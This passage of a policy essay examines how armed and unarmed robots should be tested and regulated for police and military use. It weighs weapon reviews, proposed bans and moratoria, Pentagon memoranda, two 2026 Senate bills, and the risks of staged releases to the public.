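Soldiers follow different rules in war. Under the principle of distinction, they may attack enemy fighters and military targets but not civilians, unless the civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Under the principle of precautions, soldiers must do what they feasibly can to check the target, choose a less harmful method and warn civilians.

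A soldier may usually shoot an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, but a police officer may not kill a suspect who poses none. US troops in Iraq taped a mine to a robot and used it to kill an insurgent, according to the Bangor Daily News. That may have been lawful in war, but it is a poor precedent for a police siege.

A robot can also change which precautions are feasible. Soldiers under fire may have only seconds to decide whether a figure in a doorway is a fighter or a civilian. If they can stay behind cover and send a robot ahead, they can often wait, move the camera closer or call out a warning. Commanders who use robots to protect their troops should therefore accept a stricter duty to protect civilians. In tests, people playing civilians should walk through the scene unexpectedly, and testers should count how often operators check again before firing.

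Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined the protocol to determine, before using a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military conducts legal reviews under its own policy. Lawyers ask, for example, whether a weapon can be aimed at a specific military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering.

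These lawyers need test results to answer such questions. If a targeting system mistakes farmers carrying tools for fighters, it may be impossible to use lawfully in a village, even if it works well against tanks in a desert. Reviewing the weapon does not make every later attack lawful, because commanders must still judge each one.

These reviews, like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, do not normally cover an unarmed supply robot. US city police do not seem to have an equivalent duty to review new weapons. In Dallas, the robot and the explosive were familiar, but the combination was new. A good police rule would require a review whenever officers combine equipment to use force in a new way.

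### A complete ban, a pause or an exception

The ACLU proposes the strictest rule. Stanley would ban weapons on police robots and any use of the robots to apply force to people, including pushing, nudging or pressing. Police could still use ordinary bomb-disposal robots. The Policing Project wants a moratorium on using robots for lethal or less-lethal force, perhaps until a task force has studied it. It would also stop robots from threatening people.

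| Proposal or rule | Deadly force | Pushing or restraining people |
|---|---|---|
| ACLU | Banned | Banned |
| Policing Project | Banned during a moratorium | Banned, except to rescue people or keep them away from a hazard |
| San Francisco police, November 2022 | Allowed as a last resort | No specific rule |
| San Francisco policy since December 2022 | Banned | No specific rule |

The Policing Project's rule on contact also covers obstructing someone's movement without consent, so it would rule out cornering a suspect with a robot, as Massachusetts police did in Hyannis. The rule might be too strict if the robot kept an armed man away from his hostage. But it would prevent police from treating a robot that blocks the only doorway as harmless just because it hasn't touched anyone.

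The police case for an exception is strongest when a gunman is killing people and officers cannot reach him, because a total ban could then lead to more deaths. A Massachusetts bill, H.5444, takes a middle position, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*. It would ban armed robots and the use of robots to physically restrain people, but would let police use robots in emergencies with imminent threats.

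However, an exception for "imminent threats" does not make a robot safe. San Francisco's police asked for permission to use explosives without a specific plan or published tests of the charge. A city that wants an exception should approve a particular robot, weapon and type of incident, and only after independent tests of the danger to everyone nearby. Without such tests, a ban is better, because police would otherwise be experimenting on the suspect and the neighbours.

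### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and other robot makers signed an open letter against weaponising robots, writing that doing so "raises new risks of harm and serious ethical issues", according to Axios. Boston Dynamics also forbids customers to arm its robots and can revoke their licences if they do, according to Stanley.

The pledge could deter a police force that depends on the company for repairs and software. But it does not bind firms that did not sign, such as Ghost Robotics, which has built a robot dog with a rifle for military buyers.

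Guariglia (2026), in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, warns that whether US police arm drones currently depends more on companies' ethical commitments than on law. Companies can change their minds about such commitments. In 2026, Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, said his company had been wrong to suggest that it would prevent the military from arming its drones. Bry was talking about the military, but Skydio also supplies many police departments.

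A manufacturer's promise also cannot reliably prevent improvisation. The robot in Dallas was an ordinary bomb-disposal machine, and officers quickly turned it into a weapon. Revoking the licence afterwards would not have helped anyone the explosion had injured by mistake.

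## Does urgency justify less testing?

Tests take time, and people can die while officials wait for the results. If testing delays a bomb-disposal robot by six months, technicians have to walk up to bombs themselves in the meantime. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, wrote in a January 2026 memo on AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Imperfect alignment here means AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

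### What a month of delay costs

Whether urgency justifies less testing depends on the robot and on how much testing remains. Suppose a mine-clearing robot would save one soldier's life a month but may have a fault that would kill ten people before anyone traced it. One month of tests has a 30% chance of finding such a fault, and two more months would raise that chance to 35%.

The first month of testing leads to one death through delay but prevents three on average (0.3 × 10). The next two months lead to two more deaths and prevent only 0.5 on average (0.05 × 10). On these invented figures, it would be a serious mistake either to skip the tests or to run them for all three months.

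The calculation assumes that the robot works, but a robot that nobody has tested on real mines may save no one. Officials also don't know the 30% and the 5% in advance, although they can learn something from the first weeks of testing. If testers are still finding a new fault every few days, it is too early to stop.

### The order to rewrite the autonomous weapons directive

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and ordered yearly reviews after that. The memorandum calls for faster use of AI, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that fielded systems must be robust, steerable and controllable. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*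 notes that the memorandum also requires tests for security and reliability.

By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there seemed to be no public report of a new directive, so the 2023 text presumably still applies, though the Pentagon could have changed it quietly. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive. Congress should find out about any change sooner than the public, because the department must brief the defence committees within 30 days, according to Basumallik and colleagues.

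The Pentagon is building a new Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it to start operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

A new text could change how much testing a weapon gets just by changing definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack a particular tank formation. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If the Pentagon classed the swarm as semi-autonomous, it would not need the two senior reviews, even though the drones would have to tell a scattered tank from a farmer's tractor.

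The current directive already allows for urgency, since the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior reviews but not the tests. Congress must now receive written notice of each waiver, with the reasons, within 30 days. Supporters of a faster process therefore need to identify a necessary weapon that the military could not have received in time even with a waiver.

### The counter-drone memorandum

Hegseth had already made the case against delay for one kind of equipment, systems that detect, jam or shoot down drones. On 28 September 2026, he signed a memorandum to speed up their approval. Unauthorised drones had been flying over American bases, so waiting carried an obvious risk.

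The memorandum requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk, according to the department's announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. An official who refuses a request must explain why in writing to the task force that leads the Pentagon's work against small drones. If an official does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. A corrected version dated 5 November mainly changes which lawyers handle the reviews. It also requires officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

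It is reasonable to count the harm caused by delay, which the standard risk matrix leaves out. But the announcement describes no matching report for cases where an official approves a system quickly and it then hurts someone. Refusing therefore brings extra paperwork and attention from superiors, which gives a cautious official a reason to approve. A fairer rule would require both sides to write down their predictions, so that someone could check a year later whether the delay or the approval did more harm.

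Officials must also use earlier approvals and test data from other parts of the government. This loses no evidence if the equipment and the surroundings are the same. ExecutiveGov reports that the rule helps commanders who face the same threat, but the same drone can threaten a desert base and a base beside a housing estate. Tests in the desert can show how often an interceptor hits the drone, but not how often the wreckage would hit residents of the estate. The task force adopted standard testing guidelines in March, which should at least make results from different ranges easier to compare.

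The armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Skipping an identical review loses little, because it would rarely reveal much. But small changes can add up to a new risk. If ten software updates each add 3 centimetres to a robot's stopping distance, none looks material, but together they add 30 centimetres. Reviewers should compare each update with the last version they tested, rather than with the previous version.

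Interim approvals are the riskiest step. Officials can issue them when tests indicate "low or manageable" risk, and operators then use the system while staff complete the longer-term documents. The evidence is no weaker if only documents are missing, but if tests are missing, a risk judged "manageable" could be much higher than it appears. After 300 encounters without a violation, for example, the true violation rate could still be as high as one in 100.

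The 30-day limit allows time for useful testing. A team running 200 encounters a day could complete 6,000, enough to support a limit of one violation in 2,000. Testers who need another two weeks can still ask for them, because the deadline triggers a message to Hegseth's office instead of an automatic approval.

Only one of the memorandum's four targets is weapons safety. The others are permission to operate on military networks, access to radio frequencies, and legal review, so much of the delay may have little to do with testing. If a robot waits three months for a radio frequency, officials can cut the wait to a week without losing any evidence about injuries, as long as someone still checks for dangerous interference.

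### Could the same shortcuts work for robots among people?

Sharing test data would work well for police robots. Suppose 60 police forces own the same robot dog and each records 50 stair climbs a year. If one force had no falls in a year, it could be 95% confident only that the fall rate was below about 6%. All 60 together would have 3,000 climbs, and if none ended in a fall, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about one in 1,000. The robots would need the same hardware and software, and each force would still have to test its own operators.

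Interim approval is harder to justify for a robot that police send to a barricaded man than for a counter-drone system. A counter-drone system is aimed at a machine and usually endangers people only if something goes wrong nearby, while the police robot has to approach the man every time. Police outside a flat can also often wait, whereas a base under drone attack cannot.

Hegseth's memorandum does not authorise compromises to public safety. That principle is useful, but an official deciding on a request would need a numerical limit, such as the maximum force a robot's arm may apply to a trapped hand.

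### The case for moving faster

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends broader rules on test safety for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its *Safe and Effective* (2025) points out that the risk to human life is different when nobody is on board. Testers have to push a new crewed aircraft toward its limits slowly because a mistake can kill the pilot. They can fly an uncrewed one into bad weather on the second day of testing and learn from it if it crashes.

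The lack of a driver is a good argument for faster trials on an empty range, but it does not justify shorter trials before soldiers or civilians come near the machine. The 900-kilogram load carrier can still run over the soldier walking in front of it. Testers who can wreck a few prototypes without injuring a driver should be able to collect more evidence before release, because they no longer have to avoid the conditions most likely to cause a failure.

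CNAS also recommends shared simulation tools and bringing operators and developers together early. Both can save time by helping teams find faults while they are easy to fix.

The military case for urgency is about soldiers' lives as well as competition. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, says 155 aircraft and hundreds of people helped rescue the two-person crew of an American jet shot down over Iran in April 2026. An uncrewed jet would not have required a rescue. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* also argues that Russia is learning from using autonomous drones in combat and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture".

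However, it proposes experimenting during American training exercises and measuring how systems fail as they gain more autonomy. That means starting tests earlier rather than dropping them. An army learns more about a robot from two months of driving it at dummies than from two years of debate.

Some military planners also expect the speed of battle to limit human control. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, although an official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions. If people will have no time to correct the software in battle, testing it beforehand matters more. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said humans must be confident that AI will deliver violence only where they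 intend, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

### Senator Gallego's objections

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed NSPM-11. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He asked six questions, including how the department would protect people in countries that host American forces, and requested answers by 26 June.

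He also argues that rushing a weapon into use can slow the military down. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians in an allied country, that country may close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could even trick the weapon into causing such an accident. Testers therefore need a team that tries to deceive the weapon before the military fields it.

The Patriot shootdowns in 2003 support Gallego's worry about friendly fire, since exercises had revealed the identification problem and nobody had properly fixed it. But the revised policy he objected to had not yet been written. A 90-day deadline for rewriting a policy does not by itself shorten any weapon's tests, and the new version could keep all of them.

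### What two Senate bills would require

Two bills from June 2026 would make testing autonomous weapons a legal requirement, so that a future Pentagon could not remove it by revising a directive. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, who sponsor one of the bills, accept the need to field AI quickly but write that speed "must be matched with care" (Coons and Reed (2026), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*). Senator Schiff introduced the other, the HALO Act.

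The table compares the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* with its *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*.

| | Coons–Reed bill | HALO Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks a weapon before fielding | One under secretary, who consults the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman together |
| Test conditions | Realistic, with an enemy who adapts | The same, with realistic civilian activity |
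| Modified weapons | A "substantially similar" variant counts as verified | New review if the software, task, setting, targets or expected countermeasures differ materially |
| How long the approval lasts | Three years | No fixed period, but continuous monitoring |
| Urgent need | An official can waive the updated legal review | No similar waiver |
| Failures after fielding | Data collection and an annual report to Congress | A central database of incidents and two reports a year |
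| Unarmed robots | Exempt | Largely exempt |

The HALO Act would produce better safety evidence. Its tests would have to include civilians, whom the safety clause in the Pentagon's operational test manual does not mention. Its database would also help units learn from each other's accidents. Under the Coons–Reed bill, a variant that resembles an approved weapon could skip the senior review, although the Pentagon's test director could still order tests of the change.

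The HALO Act's stricter rule on variants could be a burden in wartime. If an enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, each new countermeasure might trigger another review by three senior officials. A better rule might let testers check the changed function immediately and require the full review only for changes that affect who could be hurt.

Neither bill would do much for the load carrier unless it had a gun.

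The Coons–Reed bill has advanced further. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved an annual defence bill with largely similar language (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House version is less detailed and gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy. As of July, Basumallik and colleagues expected that the final text could differ substantially from both. The Senate sent the HALO Act to the Armed Services Committee on 8 June.

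### When does a staged release become an experiment on the public?

A staged release seems to resolve the conflict between urgency and testing. Officials let a few people use the robot under tight limits, then relax the limits as its safety record improves. Soldiers or police get some benefit early, and engineers learn from real use.

By the rule of three, a police force needs about 3,000 encounters without an injury to show with 95% confidence that its robot injures people in no more than one encounter in 1,000. If the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, that many encounters will injure three people on average. A force that relies on injuries to find out whether its robot is safe is testing it on the people nearby, even if it calls the release a pilot.

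A staged release avoids this when early failures are visible and nearly harmless. Police could remove the arm from a 32-kilogram robot dog and limit it to 0.5 metres a second. At that speed it has about 4 joules of kinetic energy, a tenth of what it has at 1.6 metres a second. They could keep it on level floors, among officers who have volunteered, and record each time it comes within a metre of someone while moving. Engineers could learn a great deal from forty such incidents, which might injure nobody.

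The limits also restrict what can be learned from the record, because a thousand slow encounters with officers are weak evidence of how the robot would perform in a fast encounter with a child. Before each new stage, the force should return to the test course and try the new speed or staircase with dummies, so that the robot never faces a condition for the first time around the public.

The force should also write down in advance what would end the stage, such as one contact with a bystander or three unexplained movements by the robot, and give the decision to stop to someone who did not request the robot. Without such a rule, officials can explain away each incident as bad luck.

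Consent matters most when the tests are incomplete. Soldiers under attack by drones may reasonably choose a half-tested interceptor, because they would bear much of the risk and receive the protection. Their commander should tell them which tests are missing. A villager beside the base may gain nothing and cannot refuse the risk, so interim approval of the interceptor should not extend to firing it over the village.

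An interim approval for a police robot could be written on the record that the chief signs. It could expire after three months, allow at most 20 deployments, limit the robot's speed to 0.5 metres a second, and bar it from using stairs or its arm. If the tests are unfinished when the approval expires, the robot should go back to the test range, and the approval should not be extended automatically.
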